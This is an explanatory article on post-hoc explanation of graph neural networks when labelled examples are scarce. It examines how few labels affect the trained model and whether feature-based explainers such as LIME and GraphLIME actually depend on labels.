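# Post-hoc explanation of graph neural networks when labelled examples are scarce

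## Graph neural networks, few labels and explanations after training

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. Researchers use these models to predict whether a molecule is toxic, for example, or to flag bank accounts that may be used for money laundering. Like most neural networks, they give an answer without a reason. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to recover the reason from the trained model by identifying the node attributes or the part of the graph behind a given prediction. These explanations are called *post-hoc* because they are produced after training, and they leave the model unchanged.

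Graph neural networks learn from labelled examples, which are often scarce. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *BAED*, a paper on learning from very few labelled nodes, that post-hoc explanation fails when labels are scarce. That would be a problem, since people most need to check models trained on only a few examples. But most post-hoc methods work from the model's outputs and never take a label as input, so it isn't obvious why a shortage of labels would make them fail.

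### From a graph to a prediction

Every node has a list of numbers called its features. In Cora, a small benchmark dataset, the 2,708 nodes are documents and the 5,429 edges are citations between them. Each document has 1,433 features, which record the words in it, and belongs to one of seven classes. A molecule is also a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and an atom's features describe properties such as its element.

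The network turns these features into predictions by *message passing*. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier models fit one scheme. Each node $v$ holds a vector $h_v^t$, which starts out as its features. One layer then does this:

$$h_v^{t+1} = U_t\Big(h_v^t, \sum_{u \in N(v)} M_t\big(h_v^t, h_u^t, e_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

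Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours and $e_{uv}$ describes the edge between $u$ and $v$, such as the type of a chemical bond. The function $M_t$ computes a message from each neighbour, and $U_t$ combines the sum of these messages with the node's current vector. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers inside $M_t$ and $U_t$. The graph convolutional network in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses a simpler layer, which takes a weighted sum of each node's own vector and its neighbours' vectors, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, and replaces any negative numbers with zero.

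One layer moves information along one edge. Suppose that *a* links to *b* and *b* links to *c*, but *a* does not link to *c*. After one layer, *b*'s vector contains information from *c*. In the next layer, *a* receives *b*'s vector, including that information. So after $L$ layers a node's vector depends only on nodes at most $L$ steps away, its *L-hop neighbourhood*, as *Two-level domain-decomposition AdaGrad method for scalable training of graph neural networks* (2026) also notes. If a two-layer model classifies a document, documents three citations away cannot have contributed to the result, so an explainer has no reason to search them.

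The step after the last layer depends on the task. In *node classification*, the model uses each node's final vector to predict that node's class, such as the topic of a paper in Cora. In *graph classification*, it predicts one class for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. To do this, a readout function first merges all the node vectors into one, in a way that doesn't depend on the order of the nodes. In both cases the output is a probability for each class.

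Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels. For node classification Kipf and Welling minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l \in \mathcal{Y}_L} \sum_{f} Y_{lf} \ln Z_{lf}$$

where $\mathcal{Y}_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $Z_{lf}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $f$ for node $l$, and $Y_{lf}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The sum runs over the labelled nodes only. Unlabelled nodes still have some influence, because their features flow into the vectors of labelled nodes nearby, but the loss has no term for their own class.

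### Why labels are scarce, and how researchers count them

Chen and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing works for labelling images and text, since almost anyone can label a photograph of a dog, but works badly for graphs, where the labeller has to understand molecular structure or patterns of fraud.

In chemistry, labels usually come from laboratory tests, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in their survey *Few-shot Molecular Property Prediction* as slow and dependent on expensive instruments and large amounts of reagents. They removed empty and duplicate entries from ChEMBL, a database of more than 2.5 million compounds and 16,000 biological targets, to see how many usable annotations each target had. They conclude that existing molecular datasets still have too few labels for ordinary supervised training. Computing a property instead of measuring it can also be slow. Gilmer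 and colleagues reported that a standard quantum-chemical calculation took about an hour on one processor core for a molecule with nine heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen), and up to eight hours for one with seventeen.

In fraud detection, labelling a case requires an investigation. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) puts the delay at weeks to months, and investigators only have time for some of the cases. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty with money laundering in *AMLgentex*, a project by Swedish banks and the research centre AI Sweden. Compliance staff have to search transaction histories before they can label a transaction, and if they report one to the authorities, the bank may never hear whether a court agreed. Some labels are also wrong. An investigator dealing with too many false alarms may flag a harmless account out of caution, or because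 it dealt with a suspicious one. Labels in this field therefore tend to be both few and noisy, and when a model does badly, it is easy to mistake one problem for the other.

Researchers measure the shortage in two ways. An *N-way K-shot* task has N classes and K labelled examples of each. These examples form the *support set*, and the model must classify further examples, the *query set*. In a 5-way 3-shot task on a citation network, the model gets fifteen labelled papers. Wang and colleagues describe the version for molecules, where each task is usually to predict a separate property. For a yes-or-no property, the support set contains K molecules that have it and K that don't.

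A "few-shot" model may have been trained on many labels. Researchers usually train it on many small tasks drawn from *base classes*, which have plentiful labels, and then test it on *novel classes*. Guan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Graph Few-Shot Learning via In-Context Learning*, call this a contradiction, because few-shot learning is supposed to work without plentiful labels. They build the training tasks from unlabelled nodes instead.

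The other measure is the *labelling ratio*, $r = |V_{\text{labelled}}| / |V|$, the share of a graph's nodes that carry a label. Kipf and Welling used 20 labels per class on Cora, or 140 labelled documents in total, a ratio of 5.2%. Chen and colleagues mostly use 1%, which on Cora is about 27 documents, or 3.9 per class. In CoauthorCS, a co-authorship network with 18,333 nodes and 15 classes, 1% gives about twelve examples per class. In Wisconsin, a set of 251 web pages in five classes, it gives only two or three labelled pages, about half an example per class, so some classes have no labelled examples.

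The two papers also differ in the data they provide about the unlabelled nodes. Kipf and Welling supplied the features of every document. Chen and colleagues define their task so that only the labelled nodes have features, arguing that privacy rules often hide the rest. That may be realistic, but it combines a shortage of labels with a shortage of features, so if a method fails under these conditions, the missing labels may not be the reason.

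### Kinds of explanation, in one molecule

A trained model might classify a compound with a nitro group (NO2, one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) on a benzene ring as mutagenic, or liable to cause mutations. The model being explained is the *target model*, and the procedure or second model that produces the explanation is the *explainer*. Compounds like this one are often used to test explainers because chemists have some idea which parts of the molecule cause mutations. The labels in MUTAG, a common dataset, record mutagenic effects on a bacterium, and *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a taxonomy of explanation methods, lists carbon rings and NO2 groups as known causes.

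A post-hoc explainer leaves the target model's weights fixed. It uses the model's input and output, and sometimes its internal parameters, according to *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023). For example, it might delete atoms from the compound one at a time and measure how far the probability of "mutagenic" falls. In a *self-explaining model*, one component selects a subgraph of the compound and another predicts from that subgraph alone. Both learn together from a loss that compares the prediction with the true label, and the selected subgraph is the explanation. Kakkad and colleagues warn that good interpretability often comes with some loss of accuracy in such models.

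Explanations also differ in which part of the input they identify as important. A *feature-based explanation* ranks node attributes, and might rank "is nitrogen" highest for the compound. A *subgraph-based explanation* selects a small set of nodes and edges, such as the three atoms of the nitro group and the bonds between them. The difference is clearer in a citation network, where a feature-based explanation lists words and a subgraph-based one lists other papers.

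Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) distinguish two standards for a good explanation in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, an experimental survey that shares its main title with the 2020 taxonomy. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model does. *Plausibility* is how convincing it is to people, which for a mutagenic compound means how well it matches what chemists think makes the compound mutagenic.

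*GNNX-BENCH* (2023) compared explainers that look for a small change to a molecule that would flip the model's prediction. In one case, RCExplainer found a change of size one, while CF² needed a change of size three. By the usual measure, the smaller change is better, but the chemists consulted for the study preferred CF² because it removed the whole nitro group. Their preference is evidence about chemistry, but it is weak evidence of which change better reflects how the model works.

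Learning about a model requires experiments on the model itself. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) tested its target model on six sets of 1,000 artificial graphs, which contained from zero to five NO2 groups attached to a scaffold of random nodes. The model classified graphs as mutagenic with greater confidence as the number of groups increased. These graphs don't resemble real compounds, so the results may not carry over fully to real ones. Still, they suggest that this model reacted to NO2 groups largely regardless of what they were attached to. Chemically, the attachment matters. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) singles out the nitro group on an aromatic ring as the most frequent and highly predictive structure, and gives an example in which moving the group off the ring makes a mutagenic compound non-mutagenic. If a model merely counts NO2 groups, an explanation that includes the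 ring would be chemically plausible but would misdescribe the model.

The explanation that chemists would consider correct also varies somewhat between papers. The benchmark in *NICE* (2026) uses 4,337 molecules, with the annotated NO2 and NH2 groups as the correct explanation. In the *GNNX-BENCH* example, the correct explanation is the benzene ring together with the NO2 group. An explainer can therefore seem more or less plausible depending on which reference explanation is used.

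Kakkad and colleagues object that post-hoc methods may extract features that are only spuriously correlated with the task. This criticism seems partly misdirected. If the target model relies on a spurious feature, a faithful explainer should identify it, because users need that information to catch a badly trained model. The criticism does hold when the explainer highlights a feature that the model doesn't use.

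### The claim about few labels

Chen and colleagues have this same use in mind. They argue that explanations matter more when labels are few, because people can tell only from an explanation whether a model has found the right features or has merely overfitted. They go on to argue that existing methods can't provide such explanations, and their argument has three parts:

- On feature-based explanation, they write that without abundant labels post-hoc methods "cannot build a mapping between features and labels". They cite LIME, a method from 2016 that approximates a model around a single input with a simpler, readable one.
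- Methods that generate a subgraph, they say, "require a ton of examples with labels" to guide the generation. Their example is XGNN (2020), which constructs a graph that the target model assigns to a chosen class.
- Methods that extract a subgraph by means of gradients need many labels "to prevent gradients from vanishing during backpropagation". A gradient here is the rate at which the model's output changes as some part of the input changes, and backpropagation is the layer-by-layer calculation of that rate from the output back to the input. They cite work by Baldassarre and Azizpour from 2019.

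The paper's introduction cites one source for each part and gives all three as reasons for building BAED, a framework that estimates the missing labels and then predicts from an extracted subgraph. The parts describe different mechanisms, so one could be right and the others wrong.

### Where a label can enter

Labels can be used to train the target model, train the explainer, and evaluate the explanation. The claim does not distinguish between these uses.

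The target model depends on labels through the loss above. At a ratio of 1% on Cora, the sum has about 27 terms instead of Kipf and Welling's 140. The weights will be different, probably worse, and any explanation of the model will change with them. Worse weights don't make the explanation worse. If the model relies on a word that just happens to occur in the few labelled papers of one class, an explanation that identifies this word is correct.

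Many post-hoc explainers have no conventional training phase, and those that do mostly learn from the target model. LIME-style *surrogate* methods, as Kakkad and colleagues describe them, run the model on many inputs similar to the one being explained and fit a simple model to its predictions. These predictions serve as labels, and the target model can generate as many as needed. XGNN's generator, in Li and colleagues' account, learns to build graphs that raise the target model's probability for a chosen class, so it also learns from the model's outputs. In self-explaining models, by contrast, the true label influences which subgraph the model selects.

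Notation may have contributed to the confusion. Kakkad and colleagues use Y both for the output that a post-hoc explainer takes from the target model and for the label that a self-explaining model learns to predict. Only the labels are scarce, so a reader who meets "a mapping from features to Y" has to work out which meaning applies.

A shortage of labels can make an explanation hard to evaluate even when it doesn't affect the explanation itself. Judging plausibility often takes more than class labels, since an expert has to mark the responsible atoms or edges in each graph. Li and colleagues note that such markings don't exist for most real datasets, and that nobody can guarantee the existing ones are correct. Testing faithfulness takes less labelling. A common test removes the explanation from the graph and measures how far the model's prediction shifts, which requires no labels. Some other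 measures compare the model's accuracy on the explanation with its accuracy on the full graph, which requires true labels for the test examples.

The direct version of the claim can't be right for an explainer that takes only the target model and its inputs. Once the weights and the input are fixed, the calculation is the same whether the model was trained on 27 labels or 2,708. The claim might still hold indirectly, because a model trained on very few labels could end up with weights that give tiny gradients, or with class probabilities so arbitrary that a generator has no meaningful target. These possibilities concern particular models and explainers, and each of the three parts of the claim has to be tested separately.

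## What few labels do to the model being explained

A shortage of labels changes the target model before any explainer runs, and even a perfect explainer can only describe that model. Training uses less of the graph, and the model can more easily fit the few labels through coincidental patterns.

### How far the labels reach

An $L$-layer network classifies each labelled node using only its $L$-hop neighbourhood, so a node more than $L$ hops from every labelled node has no effect on the trained weights.

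On Cora, a labelling ratio of 1% means about 27 labelled documents. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026), which presents a method for finding which features a graph neural network relies on, lists 5,278 edges for Cora, slightly fewer than the usual 5,429. That gives each document 3.9 neighbours on average, and each of those has 2.9 other neighbours. A two-layer network therefore draws on roughly $1 + 3.9 + 3.9 \times 2.9 \approx 16$ documents per label, or about 440 for all 27 (16% of the graph).

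This count for Cora is rough and could be off in either direction. The true number could be higher because documents with many more links than average are the most likely to be neighbours of a labelled document, but overlap between neighbourhoods lowers it. Xie, Tam and Lau (2025), in *CRoC*, a paper on detecting anomalous nodes such as fraudsters, measured the coverage on T-Soc, a dataset with 5.7 million nodes and 73 million edges. With 0.01% of the nodes labelled, a two-layer network reached 8.73% of the graph, compared with 6.6% by the rough count. With 0.1% labelled, it reached 31.47%, compared with 66%.

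In fraud detection, reaching many nodes may not be enough, because few of them belong to the class of interest. In DGraph, another dataset that Xie and colleagues describe, only 0.42% of the 3.7 million nodes are anomalous, so labelling 1% of all nodes would yield about 155 anomalies. *Graph Pre-Training Models Are Strong Anomaly Detectors* (2024) therefore uses a narrower measure, the share of unlabelled anomalies that lie within $k$ hops of a labelled one.

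The model still makes predictions for nodes that training never touched, because all nodes share the same weights. What it learns about a word in one document applies wherever that word occurs. But if a word doesn't occur anywhere within reach of a label, its first-layer weights keep their random starting values, apart from any shrinkage by a general penalty on large weights. A word that occurs in ten documents scattered at random over Cora has about a 17% chance of not occurring in any of the 16% of documents that training reached. The model still uses the word's arbitrary weights when it makes predictions, so a faithful ranking of features may list the word as important.

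Fatemi, El Asri and Kazemi (2021), in *SLAPS*, looked at the same gap from the side of the edges and called it *supervision starvation*. In their terms, an edge is starved if neither of its ends has a label or a labelled neighbour, because a two-layer network then never uses that edge to classify a labelled node. For a random graph with $n$ nodes, $m$ edges and $q$ labels, the probability that an edge is starved is

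$$\Big(1-\frac{q}{n}\Big)\Big(1-\frac{q}{n-1}\Big)\prod_{i=1}^{2q}\Big(1-\frac{m-1}{\binom{n}{2}-i}\Big)$$

The first two factors give the chance that both ends lack labels. The product runs over the $2q$ possible links between those two ends and the labelled nodes, and gives the chance that none of them exists. For a random graph of Cora's size with 140 labels, the result is 59.4%. In the real graphs, Fatemi and colleagues counted 48.8% starved edges for Cora, 65.2% for Citeseer and 91.6% for Pubmed, a citation network where only 0.3% of the nodes carry a label. With 27 labels, the formula gives about 90% for Cora, though the real share is probably somewhat lower, as it was with 140.

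These figures need care because Fatemi and colleagues studied networks that learn the graph along with the weights. In such networks, a starved edge can have a badly trained strength, which distorts predictions on new nodes. To address this, they added a second training task that needs no labels, in which a network recovers hidden node features. On Cora, this improved results by 38.0% for test nodes without a labelled neighbour and by 8.9% for the others. It also helped more with five labels per class than with twenty (16.7% against 10.0%). When the graph is given, as the citations in Cora normally are, a standard graph convolutional network has no edge strengths to learn. Starvation then only means that training ignores most of the graph, which is a milder problem.

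*Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) pointed out that a shallow network can't spread a few labels over a whole graph, and *Multi-Stage Self-Supervised Learning for Graph Convolutional Networks on Graphs with Few Labels* (2019) found that the best number of layers rises as the labelling ratio falls. But each added layer averages the node vectors again, which makes them more alike. Without the extra task, Fatemi and colleagues' network scored 66.2% on Cora with two layers, 67.1% with four and 55.8% with six. Extra layers also give an explainer more to search. By the rough count above, the neighbourhood behind a single prediction grows from 16 documents with two layers to about 144 with four.

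Graph networks can still do well with few labels. *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help* (2025) compared a graph convolutional network with logistic regression, which uses only a node's own features. With all the training labels, the graph network led by 0.853 to 0.833 on macro-F1, a score that gives every class equal weight. With 90% of those labels hidden, it led by 0.835 to 0.775. Linked nodes often share a class, so the network could use a node's neighbours to make up for missing labels. But a tenth of a large training set may still be a lot of labels, and macro-F1 doesn't measure which evidence the model used.

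With even fewer labels, training may stall. In experiments on artificial ring-shaped graphs, *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found high errors and little improvement below about 100 effective training samples, possibly because the optimiser failed to find good weights. The networks in these experiments predicted numbers on a very simple graph, so there is no reason to expect the same threshold on Cora.

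### Patterns that fit by accident

Suppose a model has to learn a 2-way 5-shot task from its ten labelled examples, and a feature is unrelated to the classes and equally likely to be 1 or 0 for each example. The feature separates the classes perfectly if it is 1 throughout one class and 0 throughout the other. This can happen in two ways, each with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, so the chance is $2/1024 = 1/512$. If all 1,433 of Cora's features behaved like this, on average about 2.8 would separate the classes by accident, and there would be a 94% chance of at least one doing so.

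The number depends heavily on how many labels there are:

| Labelled examples in each of two classes | Chance that one random feature separates them | Expected separators among 1,433 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 717 |
| 3 | 1/32 | 45 |
| 4 | 1/128 | 11 |
| 5 | 1/512 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1/524,288 | 0.003 |

With 1% of its documents labelled, Cora has about four labelled documents per class, so this calculation would give 11 accidental separators for each pair of classes. With ten labelled documents per class, there would almost certainly be none.

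With few labels, a feature that is related to the class can fit the examples worse than one that matches them by accident. A word that indicates the right class 90% of the time will fit all ten examples with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so in roughly two tasks out of three it gets at least one wrong. A feature that separates the ten examples by accident gets them all right but does no better than a coin toss on new ones. Training that only tries to fit the labels may then favour the accidental feature. This is one form of the overfitting that Guan and colleagues warn about when few-shot models adjust their weights to a handful of labels.

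Most words are missing from most documents, so a single word is unlikely to separate two classes perfectly by chance. If a word occurs in one document in twenty, the chance that it perfectly separates ten labelled documents, five from each class, is $2 \times (0.05 \times 0.95)^5$, or about one in two million. Even 1,433 such words would produce only 0.0007 perfect separators on average. But about 50 of them would, by chance, occur in at least two of the five documents of one class and in none of the other, and a network can combine many such partial separators. If there are more features than examples and no example's features are a weighted sum of the others', some weighted sum of the features fits *any* assignment of labels, including a random one.

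Words also tend to occur together, so separators come in groups. Their expected number stays the same, but one task may have none and another may have several related ones. The labelled documents may be related too. If all five examples of a class come from the same part of the citation network, they may share the vocabulary of one research group, and message passing will add more of it from their neighbours. Such a pattern is spurious for the class as a whole but much stronger than the coin-toss model would predict.

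### Different models from the same labels

When several patterns fit the labels equally well, the labels can't determine which one the model will use. Suppose two words occur in exactly the same labelled documents and in none of the other documents the model draws on to classify them. A model that relies on the first word, one that relies on the second and one that splits the weight equally between them can all have the same training loss. The first two models would need different explanations, and each explanation could be correct for its own model.

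A two-layer graph convolutional network of the size that Sahoo and Mishra use has about 92,000 weights on Cora. Twenty-seven labels leave most of these weights undetermined, so the trained model depends partly on the random starting values. Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the *Rashomon effect*, a term that Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best observed. Fewer labels should generally make this set larger, since each extra label can rule out some models that fit the others.

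Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, trained the same kinds of graph network repeatedly on the same data. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but up to a third of the misclassified nodes differed between runs. Stability was correlated with the size of the training set, and better models were generally more stable.

Explanations can change even more than predictions. Sahoo and Mishra trained four common types of graph network on 13 datasets, with five random seeds each, and listed the 20 most important features for every class. They scored the agreement between two lists by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either list. On Cora, graph convolutional networks averaged 0.90, or about 19 shared features out of 20, while the other three types scored between 0.21 and 0.33, or about seven to ten. On CiteSeer,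 graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, scored 0.11, or about four.

Not all of this instability comes from the models relying on different evidence. The seeds changed the split of the data as well as the starting weights. GRAFT also bases each list on ten example nodes, which it selects by comparing the network's internal vectors, so a retrained network may lead it to different nodes, and this can change the list a great deal. When Sahoo and Mishra kept a Cora network fixed and drew the ten nodes at random, agreement between the lists was only 0.19. They didn't vary the number of labels, so their results show that explanations can change after retraining but not how much worse this gets when labels are scarce.

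An experiment outside graph learning better separates variation caused by the model from variation caused by the explainer. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) trained five models with different seeds on data from each of several online courses. The models performed equally well, but their feature-importance scores varied widely. Keeping the model fixed and changing only the explainer's seed produced much less variation, and almost none for two of the courses. These were sequence models, but the method would also work for graph networks. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses a further control, comparing explanations only when both models predict the same class for the same input.

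Many earlier tests of graph explainers trained one target model and reran only the explainer, so they missed the variation that comes from retraining the model. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) retrained both under ten seeds, after finding that the robustness of the graph network itself varied substantially. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that self-explaining models also give inconsistent explanations when trained with different seeds. They attribute this to weak pressure to keep the selected subgraph small, which lets in redundant parts, and report that combining several models reduces the problem.

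Agreement between retrained models is reassuring but doesn't prove that an explanation is good. In Sahoo and Mishra's experiment on Squirrel, a Wikipedia dataset with five classes, one type of network produced the same 20 features in all five runs. Yet its fidelity score, which measures accuracy with only those features kept, was 0.200, about the same as guessing.

### How confident the model is

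When an explainer deletes part of a graph and measures the drop in predicted probability, the size of the drop depends partly on the model's initial confidence. A model is *well calibrated* if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. It is over-confident if fewer are correct and under-confident if more are.

Having few labels could make a model over-confident or under-confident. Once the model classifies all 27 labelled documents correctly, training can still reduce the loss by moving the probabilities of the correct classes closer to 1, which encourages over-confidence. *Weight decay*, the penalty on large weights, counteracts this. Kipf and Welling's loss is a sum over the labelled nodes, so cutting the labels from 140 to 27 makes a fixed penalty about five times as strong relative to the label loss. If the software averages over the labelled nodes instead,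 the penalty's relative strength stays roughly the same.

Recent work on graph networks has paid particular attention to under-confidence. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the last layer and argues that reducing weight decay there makes it less severe. This supports the idea that weight decay affects confidence, but it doesn't establish what happens to confidence at a labelling ratio of 1%. It is too early to assume that few-shot graph models are generally over-confident or generally under-confident.

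Either error can distort comparisons between explanations. Suppose a two-class model scores one class 4 points above the other, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98. Deleting an edge reduces the lead to 3 points and the probability to 0.95, a fall of 0.03. If all the model's scores are halved, it still classifies every input the same way, but deleting the same edge reduces the probability from 0.88 to 0.82, a fall of 0.06. The edge now appears twice as important. The order of the edges would stay the same in this example, so a ranking is safer than a fixed cut-off such as "keep every edge that matters by more than 0.05". When probabilities are very close to 1, their gradients can also be tiny, which is a separate problem for explainers that use gradients.

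### Bad explanations and bad models

A model trained on few labels may rely on a word that is associated with a class only by chance, and an explanation that names the word will look wrong to an expert even if it describes the model accurately. To test this, Sahoo and Mishra added a misleading feature that was 1 for about 95% of the nodes in one class and about 5% of the others, retrained the network, and ran GRAFT. GRAFT correctly ranked the added feature among the top three for that class in all 11 combinations of dataset and network that they tried, and first in nine of them.

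The test was fairly easy because, as Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge, counting which features are common in the class would also have found the planted one. GRAFT adds evidence, from the model's gradients, that the network was using that feature. Accidental patterns in a few-shot task would probably be harder to find, because there may be many weak ones and nobody knows in advance which they are.

If an explainer replaced the accidental word with one an expert would expect, the explanation would be more plausible but would hide the overfitting that Chen and colleagues want explanations to expose.

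When an explanation includes a strange word, the simplest check is to delete that word from the document and run the same model again. If the prediction changes, the model was using the word, and the training data or training method needs fixing. If the prediction stays the same, the explainer may be wrong, but a model with several redundant clues can also give the same answer after losing one, so it makes sense to then delete the suspected clues together. Retraining the model before the check would make the result hard to interpret, because the new model might rely on a different word.

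## Explaining a prediction by node features

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) deletes many different combinations of words from a document, runs the model each time, and produces a short list of influential words. *GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) adapts the idea to graphs by comparing a node with its neighbours instead of deleting anything. Chen and colleagues cite LIME for the first part of their claim, which concerns feature-based explanation.

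### LIME

Suppose a model gives a document a probability of 0.90 of being about genetic algorithms. LIME explains the prediction in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the document, each with a random selection of words deleted. In the simplest version for a citation network, the citations and the other documents stay as they are.
2. It runs the target model on every copy and records the probability of the class.
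3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the recorded probabilities, with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero.

With a lasso penalty, the last step minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(f(z) - w_0 - w \cdot z'\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $f(z)$ is the target model's probability for it, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros that shows which words remain in the copy. The weight $\pi(z)$ shrinks as the copy becomes less similar to the original. The coefficients $w$ are the explanation, and $\lambda$ controls how many of them are nonzero.

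This document contains the words "genetic" and "workshop". The model's probability is 0.90 with both, 0.60 without "workshop", 0.88 without "genetic" and 0.57 without either. With equal weights and no penalty, the best linear fit gives "workshop" a coefficient of 0.305 and "genetic" one of 0.025. A modest penalty would remove "genetic" from the list.

Because LIME deletes words in combination, it can also detect redundant clues. If the probability stays at 0.90 when either of two words is missing but drops to 0.30 without both, LIME's linear model gives each word a coefficient of 0.30. The model also predicts an impossible probability of 1.05 for the intact document, which illustrates Huang and colleagues' objection that a linear model may describe a graph neural network badly even close to one input. They also object that LIME does not use the graph.

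### GraphLIME

GraphLIME collects the node being explained and all nodes within $N$ hops of it. It runs the target model on each of these $n$ nodes and pairs each node's features with the model's predicted probability for one class. It then looks for the features whose differences between nodes best match the differences in the predictions, using a method called HSIC Lasso:

$$\min_{\beta_1,\dots,\beta_d \ge 0}\ \frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert \bar{L} - \sum_{k=1}^{d} \beta_k \bar{K}^{(k)} \Big\rVert_F^2 + \rho \lVert \beta \rVert_1$$

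- $\bar{L}$ is an $n \times n$ table that compares the predictions for every pair of nodes. Before rescaling, its entries are $\exp(-(y_i-y_j)^2/2\sigma_y^2)$, which is 1 for equal predictions and approaches 0 as they move apart.
- $\bar{K}^{(k)}$ is the corresponding table for feature $k$, so on Cora it shows which documents agree about one word.
- The bars mean that GraphLIME has centred each table, so that every row and column sums to zero, and divided it by its own size. The size is the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
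- $\beta_k$ is the importance of feature $k$. The first term is small when the weighted feature tables add up to something close to the prediction table.
- $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty that pushes unhelpful features to zero. The features with the largest $\beta_k$ form the explanation.

Multiplying out the first term shows what the method rewards:

$$\frac{1}{2} - \sum_{k} \beta_k\, \mathrm{NHSIC}(f_k, y) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k,m} \beta_k \beta_m\, \mathrm{NHSIC}(f_k, f_m)$$

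NHSIC is a normalised form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which measures how strongly two quantities depend on each other, including non-linearly. A feature scores higher if it is strongly related to the predictions, and lower if it is strongly related to features already in the list. This keeps the list short, but it can leave out a feature that carries the same information as a listed one, so deleting the listed feature may not change the prediction.

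On Cora, each feature records whether a word is present or absent, so the width $\sigma_x$ cancels out and the NHSIC of two words is their squared correlation across the neighbourhood. Squaring removes the sign, so a word that lowers the predicted probability can score as high as one that raises it. If a word occurs in every document of the neighbourhood, its kernel matrix is all zeros after centring, so GraphLIME can't select it, however much the model relies on it.

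### What the surrogate learns from

Neither LIME nor GraphLIME uses true labels. LIME fits $f(z)$ and GraphLIME fits $y_i = f(x_i)$, both of which are outputs of the target model. GraphLIME's inputs are the trained classifier, the graph, the node to explain and the number of features to return, so an unlabelled neighbour is as useful to it as a labelled one. The terminology can be misleading because HSIC Lasso is a "supervised" method and Huang and colleagues call the model's prediction its label.

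LIME and GraphLIME therefore map features to predictions rather than to labels. Chen and colleagues say that mapping features to labels requires abundant labels. They run LIME in their own experiments with 1% of the nodes labelled, and describe it as a method with no parameters to train.

LIME would give "workshop" the same coefficient of 0.305 whether the word indicates the class or only coincides with it in the few labelled papers, because LIME doesn't compare the model's predictions with the papers' true classes.

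### Few neighbours and flat predictions

GraphLIME can also fail because a node has too few neighbours. By the rough count used earlier, a two-hop neighbourhood on Cora has about 16 documents, and GraphLIME has to choose among 1,433 words. On Citeseer, where Chen and colleagues list 3,703 features and an average of 2.85 links per document, the same count gives about nine documents.

With so few documents, GraphLIME cannot tell many words apart. Six documents can contain a word in $2^6 = 64$ different patterns. Two of these are constant, and swapping presence and absence gives the same table, so at most 31 distinct tables remain. If twelve words occur only in the document being explained, they all have the same table, and GraphLIME has no basis for ranking them. Toyokuni and Yamada (2023) point out in *Structural Explanations for Graph Neural Networks using HSIC* that HSIC Lasso is a convex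 problem, so a solver can find the best possible score, but many different lists achieve that score when words are tied.

The predictions can also be too similar to explain. Here is a neighbourhood of six documents in which the model gives nearly the same probability every time:

| Document | Prediction | "robot" | "sensor" | "learning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (explained) | 0.971 | yes | yes | yes |
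| 2 | 0.971 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.971 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.970 | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.970 | no | no | yes |
| 6 | 0.970 | no | no | yes |

"Robot" matches the predictions perfectly, so its NHSIC with them is 1. "Sensor" has a correlation of 1/3 with them and an NHSIC of 1/9. "Learning" doesn't vary, so it gets no score. With $\rho = 0.1$, the solution is $\beta = 0.9$ for "robot" and 0 for "sensor", and GraphLIME gives "robot" as the explanation for the prediction.

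That answer explains the difference between 0.971 and 0.970, but not why the probability is 0.971 in the first place, which might be entirely because of "learning". The size of the difference doesn't affect the result, because GraphLIME divides the prediction table by its own norm. If the last three predictions were 0.07, the solution would be the same. If the predictions for documents 3 and 4 swapped, a change of only 0.001 in each, "sensor" would get 0.9 and "robot" would get 0.

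In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) write the objective without the division, so the tables are centred but not rescaled. With both widths set to 1, the connection between "robot" and the predictions is then about two millionths, far below the penalty, so every coefficient is zero. An empty explanation is at least a clear sign that there was nothing to fit. The normalised version divides by zero if all six predictions are exactly equal, which can easily happen when the user gives GraphLIME yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities, as Huang and colleagues allow.

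Predictions can be nearly the same across a neighbourhood even when labels are plentiful. Linked documents often share a class, and message passing makes their vectors more alike, so a well-trained model may be 97% confident about every node in the neighbourhood. Predictions also barely vary when a poorly trained model gives every class about the same probability everywhere. In both cases, the user should check the spread of the predictions before trusting the list of features.

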